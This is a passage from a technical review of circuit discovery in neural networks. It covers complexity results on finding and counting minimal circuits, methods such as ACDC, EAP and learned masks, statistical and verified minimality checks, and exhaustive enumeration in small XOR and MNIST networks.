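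A similar method works for any monotone test. It finds one minimal circuit, then tests the whole network without each of that circuit's components, one at a time. If any of these tests succeeds, there is another minimal circuit that doesn't use the missing component. If they all fail, every faithful circuit must contain all the components of the first one, which is therefore the only minimal circuit. For 144 heads, this takes at most 288 tests. So it can be easy to tell whether there is more than one minimal circuit, even when counting them all is infeasible. The method depends on monotonicity, so it would fail on the XOR network.

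Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had earlier found that either finding or counting can be the harder task. They studied explanations of single decisions, so their components are the features of an input. One problem is to find the smallest set of features whose values alone determine the decision. Another is to fix some of the features and count the ways of filling in the rest that lead to a positive decision.

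For a perceptron, which makes its decision from a single weighted sum, finding the smallest set is fast but counting is #P-complete. For a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input, finding the smallest set is NP-complete but counting is fast. Both problems are hard for multilayer perceptrons, where finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and counting is #P-complete.

Barceló and colleagues also found theoretical evidence that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. Adolfi and colleagues didn't find this for circuits, where W[1]-hardness persists even at a small fixed depth. Adolfi's group proved that finding a small set of features that decides the network's output is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

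### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that nobody trains networks to encode cliques. The theorems rule out fast algorithms that work on every multilayer perceptron, but researchers only need one that works on the networks they study. Such an algorithm could exist despite the theorems, just as SAT solvers can solve many practical instances of an NP-complete problem.

Counting can also be easy if the circuits have a regular structure. Suppose 40 components form a ring, and the output is right only if every neighbouring pair keeps at least one member. In a minimal circuit, each missing component must be two or three places from the next one, so the number of minimal circuits for a ring of *n* is the number for *n* − 2 plus the number for *n* − 3. Rings of three, four and five components have 3, 2 and 5 minimal circuits, and 35 additions give 76,725 for a ring of 40.

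Less regular graphs can allow this too. *Linear time algorithms for counting the number of minimal vertex covers* deals with interval graphs, in which each vertex is a segment of a line and edges connect segments that overlap. For these graphs, an algorithm can count the smallest minimal covers, or the largest, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

In Simas's digit classifier, the structure comes from a decision tree. Its final branches divide the 4.3 billion combinations into boxes that each have one prediction, so comparing the boxes is enough to determine which blocks are necessary. Simas had the tree to work with, but researchers studying a language model would first have to find a comparable structure, which could be as hard as the original problem.

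Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about trained networks to assume any particular structure. Without such an assumption, the worst case determines which problems an algorithm can be guaranteed to solve. Worst-case results are therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that a method finds the smallest circuit in every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to search.

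Adolfi and colleagues also argue that experiments show signs of real difficulty, since existing methods often disagree with one another and often find circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary components. They note that the popular approach of removing one component at a time runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, though it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

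This evidence is weaker, because methods can disagree for reasons unrelated to complexity. They may rely on rough estimates of each component's importance, or they may use different ablations, which Miller and colleagues showed can change the correct circuit. Methods would also disagree if a network had several minimal circuits and each method found a different one.

Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as a structure that might help. If a network has many interchangeable components, a search is more likely to find a faithful circuit, but there are also more circuits to list. In the example of 40 components in 20 interchangeable pairs, one pass finds a minimal circuit, but a full list would contain over a million.

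The theorems apply directly only to a limited extent to a task such as IOI in GPT-2 small, because they describe how the difficulty grows across all possible networks and set no minimum time for any particular one. They also assume that the circuit's output matches the network's exactly, and some of the proofs use binary outputs, whereas language-model researchers usually accept an average difference within some tolerance. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. They argue that their results apply to neuron-level circuits in transformers, since transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, but circuits of attention heads are a different case.

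The theorems also don't imply that real tasks have many circuits. A problem can be #P-hard even if many of its instances have only one solution or none. But the theorems do mean that if researchers report a complete count for a network too large to enumerate, they must have relied on some special property of that network, such as monotonicity or a regular pattern of redundancy. They need to show that the network has that property.

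## How do researchers find and check one small circuit without testing every subset?

Researchers who want to explain how a model does a task usually settle for one small circuit. Their methods need between one run of the model and one run per edge, so they remain feasible even when there are too many subsets to test. None of the popular methods guarantees a minimal circuit, so researchers also need to check the result.

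### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It automates what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges and does the following:

1. Replace the value on the edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the task.
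2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so GPT-2 small needs at most 32,491 tests. At one millisecond each, that is about 32 seconds. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which the model should complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

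The threshold limits how much each deletion can add to the divergence, but not the total. If τ is 0.001 and ACDC deletes 30,000 edges, the divergence could in principle approach 30. Most deletions probably add far less, but the researcher still has to check whether the final circuit is faithful.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it failed to recover the heads that do this when its metric was the difference between the two names' scores. With KL divergence as the metric, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

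### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates the effect of each replacement instead of measuring it. It uses gradients, which say how much the output would change for a tiny change in a value inside the network. For each edge,

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{corrupted value} - \text{original value}) \times \text{gradient}$$

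Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and each extra unit lowers the task score by 0.1. The estimated effect of switching to the corrupted value is then 3 × −0.1 = −0.3. Real edges carry long lists of numbers, so EAP does this multiplication for each number and adds up the products. It then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is chosen by the researcher.

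A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. The whole method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the value. This rules out KL divergence as the measure. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest it can be, so the gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. EAP therefore uses a measure of task performance, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

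A variant called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) takes the gradient at several points between the original and the corrupted run. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that makes every replacement partially at each point, for example one fifth of the way. Each score is an average over these points, so it depends less on the slope at the start.

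Scores that take less compute can produce worse circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares ACDC and EAP-IG at the same circuit size in models with more than 160 million parameters. The ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15%. Larger EAP-IG circuits might recover more, but they would be further from minimal.

This seems to contradict the title of the EAP paper, but that paper judged the methods differently, by how well they recovered circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. Conmy and colleagues used the same test and warned that hand-mapped circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The test is even less reliable if a task has several circuits, because an algorithm scores lower for finding a valid one that nobody has published.

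### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach is to give each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the edge carries its normal value, at 0 it carries the corrupted value, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts all the masks together while leaving the model's own weights alone. It tries to minimise

$$\text{difference from the full model} + \lambda \times \text{amount of the network kept}$$

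where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. At the end, each mask has to become 0 or 1.

Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, works this way and was practical even for CodeLlama-13B. DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes individual weights as well as edges. Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 1,000 steps take 2,000 passes however many edges there are. Yin, Wei and colleagues point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) that this kind of optimisation can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

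Learned masks may also find circuits that have little to do with what the model learned. Conmy and colleagues tested an early mask method, Subnetwork Probing, on networks whose trained weights they had reset. With zero ablation, and to some extent with corrupted values, the method could still improve the match by choosing the right parts. They took this as a sign that it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

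### Predicting one component from another

Yin and colleagues propose CircuitLasso, a method that needs less computation. It runs the model normally on a set of prompts and records the activity of the model's components. It then predicts each component's activity from the components before it using Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most weights to zero. The non-zero weights become the edges of the circuit.

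CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per prompt, with no backward passes or ablations. Its regression adds computation that grows with the square of the number of activity values recorded at each location. Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso needs less computation than EAP-IG when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations studied. They report that it matches the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG on a benchmark of 16 synthetic networks and IOI, with a fraction of the computation.

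An edge in this circuit means that one component's activity helps to predict another's, which doesn't show that cutting the edge would affect the task. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't optimise faithfulness directly, as mask methods do. The circuit can also reflect an arbitrary choice, because if two earlier components always have the same activity, Lasso can put all the weight on either one or split it between them with the same fit and penalty.

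| Method | Runs of the model | Total for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one for each edge | up to 32,491 |
| EAP | two forward, one backward | 3 |
| EAP-IG | two forward, then one forward and one backward per intermediate point | 12 with five points |
| Edge Pruning, DiscoGP | one forward and one backward per training step | 2,000 with 1,000 steps |
| CircuitLasso | one forward | 1, plus the regression |

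The totals are for one batch of prompts. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG appear in experiments from 2026, and Yin and colleagues treat EAP-IG as the state of the art among methods that intervene on the model. They discuss Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which learn masks, as current alternatives but leave a comparison with learned masks to future work.

### When either of two components is enough

Redundancy can hide a component from a method that removes components one at a time. In an example Niels and Iván base on backup heads, component A does half of a task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. B1 normally suppresses B2, but if B1 is missing, B2 takes over.

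| Components kept | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 |
| A, B1 | 1 |
| A, B2 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 |

Ablating either B1 or B2 alone has no effect. A researcher who tested each component in the intact network and discarded everything that seemed useless would discard both and lose half the score.

Greedy removal avoids this mistake because it tests each component in what remains of the network. If it tests B1 first, it removes B1, and B2 becomes essential. If it tests B2 first, it removes B2 and keeps B1. Both results are minimal circuits, but neither run shows that the other circuit exists.

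ACDC returns the same circuit each time it tests edges in the same order. At each node, Conmy and colleagues' version tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones. If an early head and a late head can replace each other as inputs to that node, ACDC therefore removes the late one's edge and keeps the early one's. Conmy and colleagues note that a different order changed the results in one of their experiments.

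With a monotone test, greedy removal can return any minimal circuit, depending only on the order in which it tests the components. If it first tests all the components outside a particular minimal circuit, it removes them all and then can't remove anything else. In the example of 40 components in 20 interchangeable pairs, it could return any of the 1,048,576 minimal circuits.

Gradient scores have a similar problem. Suppose two components each output 1, and the next neuron adds them up but never outputs more than 1. The sum is 2, so a small decrease in either component changes nothing, and EAP gives both a score of zero. EAP-IG does better because it shrinks both components together. Once they fall below one half, the output starts to drop, so both get a positive score. But the scores are equal and don't show that either component alone would have been enough.

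### When components cancel out

In the XOR network, greedy removal finds none of the five minimal circuits. It removes only v6 and stops with five components, although v1 alone is enough. All 720 orders of testing the components give the same five-component circuit.

Greedy removal can also fail on networks that don't involve XOR. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that takes an input *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs *x* plus any number of cancelling pairs. In each pair, one neuron adds ReLU(*x*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the other subtracts it. Removing one neuron from a pair breaks the output, but removing both leaves it intact. With 100 pairs, greedy removal keeps all 201 neurons, although one would be enough.

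Learned masks can avoid this problem because they change many components at once. If the masks of two cancelling components fall at the same rate, their contributions keep cancelling until both reach zero. Interchangeable components are harder to handle. In the example with the capped sum, setting both masks to 0.5 gives the same output as setting one to 1 and the other to 0, so rounding can keep both components or remove both.

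### Checking a circuit by sampling

A search can stop too early, so researchers need to check separately whether the result contains anything unnecessary. Wang and colleagues set out two criteria for the IOI circuit besides faithfulness. Here, *F* is the score on the task, *C* is the circuit and *G* is the full network.

- Completeness: for every subset *K* of *C*, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*G* without *K*)| is small.
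- Minimality: for every component *v* in *C*, there is some subset *K* of the other components such that removing *v* as well as *K* from the circuit changes the score a lot.

The minimality criterion includes the subset *K* to account for backups. In the example with A, B1 and B2, choosing *K* = {B2} shows that B1 has a role.

There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested completeness on a sample. According to Niels and Iván, they used random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets that a greedy search built to maximize the gap.

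Sampling subsets can prove that a component meets the minimality criterion, because a single suitable subset *K* is enough. Completeness must hold for every subset, so sampling can't prove it, but can disprove it by finding one subset where it fails.

The minimality criterion can approve a circuit that is too large, even if researchers test every subset. In Niels and Iván's example, a component A does the task and two constants, +1 and −1, cancel out. The three together are faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' criteria, but so is A alone.

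The same example has other odd consequences:

- The circuit {A, −1} counts as minimal, although removing −1 would repair it. The criterion only considers the size of the change, not whether the score goes up or down.
- The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete.
- If a researcher treats the two constants as one component, the full network is no longer minimal. Splitting that component in two makes the network minimal again.

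Niels and Iván therefore argue that a minimality score should apply to groups of components instead of single ones. That would detect the cancelling pair, but there would again be too many groups to test.

### Checking a circuit against random edges

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use statistical tests to evaluate circuits without searching the space of circuits. To test minimality, they check whether each edge in a circuit matters more than an edge that is almost certainly unimportant.

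To measure how much a useless edge affects the score, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than, and 1,000 times for the other tasks. Each edge in the real circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random edges. The circuit fails if there is clear evidence that an edge doesn't meet this threshold, after correcting for testing many edges.

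This takes about 21,000 evaluations for the IOI circuit, which has 1,041 edges according to Conmy and colleagues. The circuit has about 2 × 10³¹³ subsets of edges.

The second test, for equivalence, checks faithfulness by measuring whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The third, for independence, checks for redundancy by removing the circuit and measuring whether the score of the rest of the model is unrelated to the full model's score. Shi and colleagues applied all three tests to two circuits in networks compiled from known programs and to four that researchers had found in trained models.

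| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley") | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (the next variable name in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, Greater-Than and IOI, fail every test. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from them, starting with the least important. Greater-Than could lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful, and IOI could lose about a fifth. The IOI circuit's faithfulness both rose and fell as edges were removed, so this test of faithfulness isn't monotone.

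Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the data didn't rule the property out, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The Docstring circuit passes the minimality test, even though a few of its edges can be removed without any loss. Random edges in that small model had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect was enough for a circuit edge to pass.

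The minimality test also removes one edge at a time, so it is subject to both kinds of failure. Two edges that cancel each other would pass the test. It would flag two interchangeable edges as unnecessary, and a researcher could safely delete either one, but deleting both would break the circuit.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with ones they built from random paths through the network. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the Induction and Docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

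They reason that if a circuit is responsible for a task, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they happen to contain it. If the network had other ways to do the task, random circuits could match it more often, so the comparison gives some evidence about whether other circuits exist. The two rates were broadly similar, and closer for Induction than for Docstring. But each comparison used only 100 random circuits, which would be unlikely to include a small alternative made of particular edges.

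### Searches with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues match search methods to the grades of minimality they can guarantee.

The fastest method is a binary search from Adolfi and colleagues. It puts the components in a list and looks for a point where removing everything before it is safe but removing one more component isn't. Such a point exists because removing nothing is safe and removing everything isn't. The search tests the halfway mark, keeps the half that must contain such a point, and repeats. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this takes 15 tests.

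The result is quasi-minimal, but it may be as large as the whole network. On the XOR network with the components in order, the search tries removing v1 to v3, then v1 alone. Both removals fail, so the search stops after two tests and returns all six components.

A single greedy pass takes *n* tests for *n* components. Without monotonicity, its result may not even be locally minimal, because a component that was needed early in the pass can become unnecessary later. Suppose a network adds the output of A, which does the task, to three constants, +2, −1 and −1, and an error of up to 1 is acceptable. If the pass tests +2 first, it keeps it, because removing it would leave an error of 2. It then removes one −1, which leaves an error of 1, and keeps the other, because removing both would leave an error of 2. Removing +2 would now leave an error of only 1, but the pass doesn't test it again.

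| Step | Removed | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | +2 | −2 | keep |
| | one −1 | +1 | remove |
| | the other −1 | +2 | keep |
| Second pass | +2 | −1 | remove |
| | the other −1 | 0 | remove |

The first pass leaves three components, and only A remains after the second. Hadad and colleagues' exhaustive version repeats the pass until nothing changes, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so the number of tests is *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1, or roughly *n*²/2. For GPT-2 small's edges, that would be about 528 million tests, which would take about six days at one millisecond each.

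With a monotone test, one pass is enough to guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, for the same reason that one pass finds a minimal vertex cover.

Hadad and colleagues' monotone test requires the circuit to match the model on every input within a small distance of a real one, whatever permitted values the removed components take.

They tested these requirements separately on four image models. The components were neurons in the MNIST digit classifier and filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three. The table gives averages for a single greedy pass with formal verification.

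| Model | Components | Circuit faithful on all nearby inputs | Time | Circuit faithful for all nearby replacement values | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 34 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 72 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| TaxiNet, runway images | 8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

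The paper also gives the MNIST network 31 neurons, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. The two circuit sizes aren't directly comparable, because the tolerance was stricter for replacement values in every model except TaxiNet. On CIFAR-10 it was 20 times stricter, which may explain why that circuit kept almost every filter.

The guarantee for nearby inputs didn't require much larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues checked only sampled inputs, the circuits were 0.7 to 3.3 components smaller on average. On MNIST, the verified circuits contained nearly all the neurons in the sampled ones, missing fewer than one on average.

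The TaxiNet model is small enough for a complete count. It has 256 subsets of filters, and each verified test took about 22 seconds, so testing them all would take about an hour and a half for each batch of images. For the MNIST network, this would take about 10,000 years.

### Blocking sets

To get closer to the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set contains at least one component from every faithful circuit. With a monotone test, these are exactly the sets whose removal breaks the full network.

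In the example with backups, {A} and {B1, B2} are both blocking sets. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, which makes it a hitting set for them. Conversely, a circuit that hits every blocking set must be faithful, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set that it doesn't hit. The minimal circuits are therefore the minimal hitting sets, here {A, B1} and {A, B2}, and the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set.

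Their algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Remove each single component from the full network, then each pair, then each group of three, and record which removals break it. Skip any group that contains a known blocking set.
2. After each size, use a solver to find the smallest set that hits all the blocking sets found so far.
3. Test that set. If it is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. If not, continue with larger groups.

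Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it. Even if the algorithm stops early, the size of the solver's answer is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because a faithful circuit has to hit every blocking set, including the known ones.

Hadad and colleagues ran the blocking-set method on the MNIST network for 50 images, testing groups of up to three neurons. The tests don't depend on one another, so the researchers divided the 6,579 groups among 14 parallel processes. In some runs, the greedy circuit was exactly as small as the lower bound. If the test is monotone, this proves that no smaller circuit exists. In other runs, the solver's answer was itself faithful. Binary search was the fastest method but gave the largest circuits, and the blocking-set method was the slowest.

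The proof that the test is monotone assumes that the removed components can take any mixture of values from different inputs. In the experiment, though, the verifier takes all the removed neurons' values from the same nearby input. This covers every combination the network can produce on a single nearby input but may miss mixtures from different inputs, so the test may not be fully monotone.

### Could blocking sets reveal every minimal circuit?

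Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for one smallest circuit, but researchers could use the same duality to list all the minimal circuits. They cite a precedent in logic, where Liffiton and colleagues (2016) enumerated the minimal contradictory subsets of a set of constraints.

The search keeps two lists, one of minimal circuits and one of minimal blocking sets. In each round, a solver looks for a set of components that contains no known circuit and hits every known blocking set. The researcher then tests it:

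- If the set is faithful, greedy removal shrinks it to a minimal circuit, which must be new.
- If it isn't, the search adds components for as long as the set stays unfaithful. Everything left outside is then a new minimal blocking set.

When the solver can't find another set to test, the list of circuits is complete. In the backup example, the search might start with all three components, shrink them to {A, B2}, and then find {A, B1}. Testing {B1, B2} would give the blocking set {A}, and testing {A} would give {B1, B2}. Any further set would have to contain A and either B1 or B2, so it would contain a known circuit, and the search would end.

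Each round adds a new entry to one of the lists and takes at most *n* + 1 tests, so the total number of tests is at most *n* + 1 times the number of minimal circuits and minimal blocking sets combined. If the MNIST network had 100 of each, the search would need at most 7,000 tests. At 18 seconds per test, the average for the searches with nearby inputs, 7,000 tests would take about 35 hours.

Either list can be very long. With 40 components in 20 interchangeable pairs, there are only 20 minimal blocking sets, one for each pair, but over a million minimal circuits. If instead any complete pair can do the whole task, there are only 20 minimal circuits but over a million minimal blocking sets. Either search could take up to 43 million tests, or 12 hours at one millisecond each, even though the second would find just 20 circuits. A researcher who stops early still has a correct but possibly incomplete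 list, and its length is a lower bound on the number of minimal circuits.

The procedure also needs a monotone test, and the IOI results show that the usual tests for language models aren't monotone. Formal verification could provide a monotone test, but Hadad and colleagues note that transformers remain a major challenge for current verifiers.

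## What does complete enumeration find in networks small enough to allow it?

Exhaustive search works on any network with few enough components, without a monotone test or formal verification. Such networks are too small to process language, so researchers have enumerated circuits in networks that compute logic gates such as AND and XOR.

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on these gates and ran each candidate circuit as a standalone network with all other edges removed, which amounts to zero ablation. They call a circuit perfect if it has zero error, meaning it gives the right answer on all four combinations of two input bits. The networks learn to output numbers close to 0 or 1, but only the rounded answer matters, so anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

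Discovery methods can miss a circuit because of a bad estimate, which can't happen in an exhaustive search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's measured effect varies a lot from one input to another, which is one reason discovery methods can miss circuits this way.

### One XOR network with 85 perfect circuits

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one network trained on XOR. They then counted each circuit's interpretations, which are the ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron so that the gates together produce XOR. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

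One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose its output is the difference between two neurons, and the answer is 1 if the difference is above 0.2.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which of its values count as "on". The first neuron is an OR gate if everything above 0.2 counts, and an AND gate if only values above 0.8 count. The second neuron can also be either, depending on whether 0.1 counts as on. XOR means "OR but not AND", so the researcher can read the first neuron as OR and the second as AND, or the other way round, and both readings fit the circuit perfectly.

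In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues describe another network with fewer perfect circuits (59) but more interpretations (114,230). The number of circuits is therefore a poor guide to the number of interpretations.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that carry out its steps. They tested each match by replacing values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

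### How many of the 85 are minimal?

The 85 circuits are perfect, but many may contain others in the set. Hadad and colleagues give a six-component example in which 16 circuits were faithful but only five were minimal. They note that its XOR gates can be built from ordinary neurons, since x1 XOR x2 equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Other constructions also work, and a network can contain more than one.

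Consider a network with five hidden neurons. The first layer has two:

- p = x1 + x2
- q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1

The second layer has three:

- r = p
- s = ReLU(p − 1)
- t = ReLU(p − 2q)

The output is r − 2s + t, and the answer is 1 if this is above 0.5. The network computes XOR twice, once as r − 2s and once as t. Six of its 32 subsets of hidden neurons compute XOR perfectly.

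| Circuit | Output with no, one or two inputs on | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| {p, r, s} | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| {p, q, t} | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| {p, s, t} | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| {p, q, r, s} | 0, 1, 0 | no, it contains {p, r, s} |
| {p, q, s, t} | 0, 1, −2 | no, it contains {p, q, t} |
| all five | 0, 2, 0 | no |

The first two circuits are the two ways of computing XOR that the network was built with. The third, {p, s, t}, is a side effect of running circuits on their own. In the full network, q makes t equal 0 when both inputs are on. Without q, t equals 2, and s happens to correct it. The circuit is perfect and minimal, but t does a different job in it than in the full network. Counts of standalone circuits may include others like this.

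Few or many of the 85 perfect circuits could be minimal. A network with a single minimal circuit and seven other edges that made no difference would have 2⁷ = 128 perfect circuits. At the other extreme, all 85 could be minimal, with none containing another.

An XOR circuit in this network needs at least three hidden neurons. With only one in each hidden layer, the output can only rise or only fall as the weighted sum of the inputs increases, and XOR requires it to do both. The arrangement with the fewest edges has one neuron in the first layer and two in the second, as in {p, r, s}. It uses six edges: two from the inputs, two between the layers and two to the output. With two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, both first-layer neurons need edges from both inputs, which brings the total to seven.

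With *k* neurons in each hidden layer, there are *k* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ways to choose the neurons for a six-edge circuit. An XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer can therefore have at most nine circuits of the smallest possible size. It could have many more minimal circuits, because larger circuits can also be minimal.

### The sparsity cut-off

Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that keep less than 70% of the network (a sparsity cut-off of 0.3), so their counts are lower bounds. In a network with three neurons per hidden layer, the cut-off limits a circuit to at most 12 of the 18 edges.

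The cut-off excludes about 5% of all subsets of edges, but it may exclude a much larger share of the perfect circuits, because the excluded subsets are closest to the full network and so most likely to contain everything a circuit needs. In the five-neuron example, the same cut-off applied to neurons would allow circuits of at most three neurons, which would exclude three of the six perfect circuits.

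In that example, the three remaining circuits happen to be the minimal ones. In general, the cut-off can exclude a minimal circuit if it is large, but any circuit that looks minimal among those listed really is. Every subset of a sparse circuit is also sparse, so any smaller perfect circuit inside it would be on the list too.

Anyone with the list of 85 could therefore find the minimal ones without running the network again, by checking whether any circuit on the list contains another. This would take 3,570 pairwise comparisons. Méloux and colleagues report the number of perfect circuits, but not the result of such a check.

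### Wider networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000.

That is about a 24,000-fold increase, but the number of edge subsets grew about a billionfold, so explanations became rarer relative to the number of candidates. The figures include interpretations as well as circuits, so they don't show how quickly the number of circuits grew. For XOR, the number of possible six-edge circuits rises only from 2 to 50 over the same range, so nearly all the growth for that gate would have to come from larger circuits or additional interpretations.

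Training a network on more gates, up to four at once, instead reduced the number of explanations. A plausible reason is that the gates share the same few neurons, which leaves less spare capacity for alternatives.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, looks at what makes a unique circuit more likely. It also trains small MLPs on Boolean tasks, and varies four things:

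- **Width.** Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in agreement with Méloux and colleagues.
- **L1 regularisation.** This penalises the total size of the weights during training and pushes many of them towards zero. It had only a weak correlation with uniqueness.
- **Orthogonalisation.** This pushes neurons to respond to different patterns. Its correlation with uniqueness was also weak.
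- **Task complexity.** This was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits.

A sparse network can still have two separate routes to the answer, which may be why regularisation and orthogonalisation had weak results. The results are still a little surprising, because one might expect fewer alternative circuits in a network with fewer active weights to form them.

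Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had more to learn, while the workshop study links simpler tasks to a single pathway. The two studies may be counting different things, which would explain the apparent conflict. A network with one minimal circuit and seven irrelevant edges has 128 perfect circuits but only one way of doing the task. A network whose components are all split between two separate circuits may have only a few perfect circuits but two ways of doing the task. If a simpler task moves a network from the second situation to the first, the number of perfect circuits rises while the number of minimal circuits falls.

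This reading would reconcile the findings, but it assumes that a "causal pathway" corresponds roughly to a minimal circuit. The studies also change the task in different ways, since learning several gates at once is different from computing one harder function.

### Enumerating the end of a larger network

Méloux and colleagues also studied a network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. It was too large to enumerate completely, so they searched only its last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

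They argue that the full network must have at least as many valid circuits as its last layers do. Adding all the earlier layers to a valid circuit in the last layers gives a valid circuit in the full network, and different circuits remain different after this addition. The argument is correct and doesn't assume monotonicity.

The argument doesn't apply to minimal circuits, though. A single minimal circuit with 12 irrelevant components would give 4,096 valid circuits, so the 3,209 could all contain the same minimal circuit. The circuits also probably contain unnecessary components, because every earlier layer was kept intact.

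Suppose, however, that researchers counted the minimal circuits in the last layers, treating the earlier layers as fixed. With a monotone test, the full network would have at least as many minimal circuits. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Take a minimal circuit *C* in the last layers. Together with all the earlier layers, it is faithful, so it contains some minimal circuit *M* of the full network.
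2. Restore all the earlier components to *M*. By monotonicity, the result is still faithful.
3. The last-layer part of *M* is therefore enough when the earlier layers are intact. Since *C* was minimal, that part must be the whole of *C*.
4. Different choices of *C* therefore lead to different minimal circuits of the full network.

Without monotonicity, the second step can fail. Suppose the early part of a network has two components, e1, which carries the right answer, and e2, which carries interference. The late part has four components, and the output is their sum:

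- d = e1 + e2
- g = e2
- c1 = −e2
- c2 = −e2

In the full network, the interference from e2 cancels, leaving e1. If the early part is fixed, d needs either c1 or c2 to cancel the interference, so the late part has two minimal circuits. But if researchers can also remove e2, the interference disappears, and {e1, d} is the only minimal circuit in the full network. Searching only the late part would therefore overstate the number of minimal circuits.

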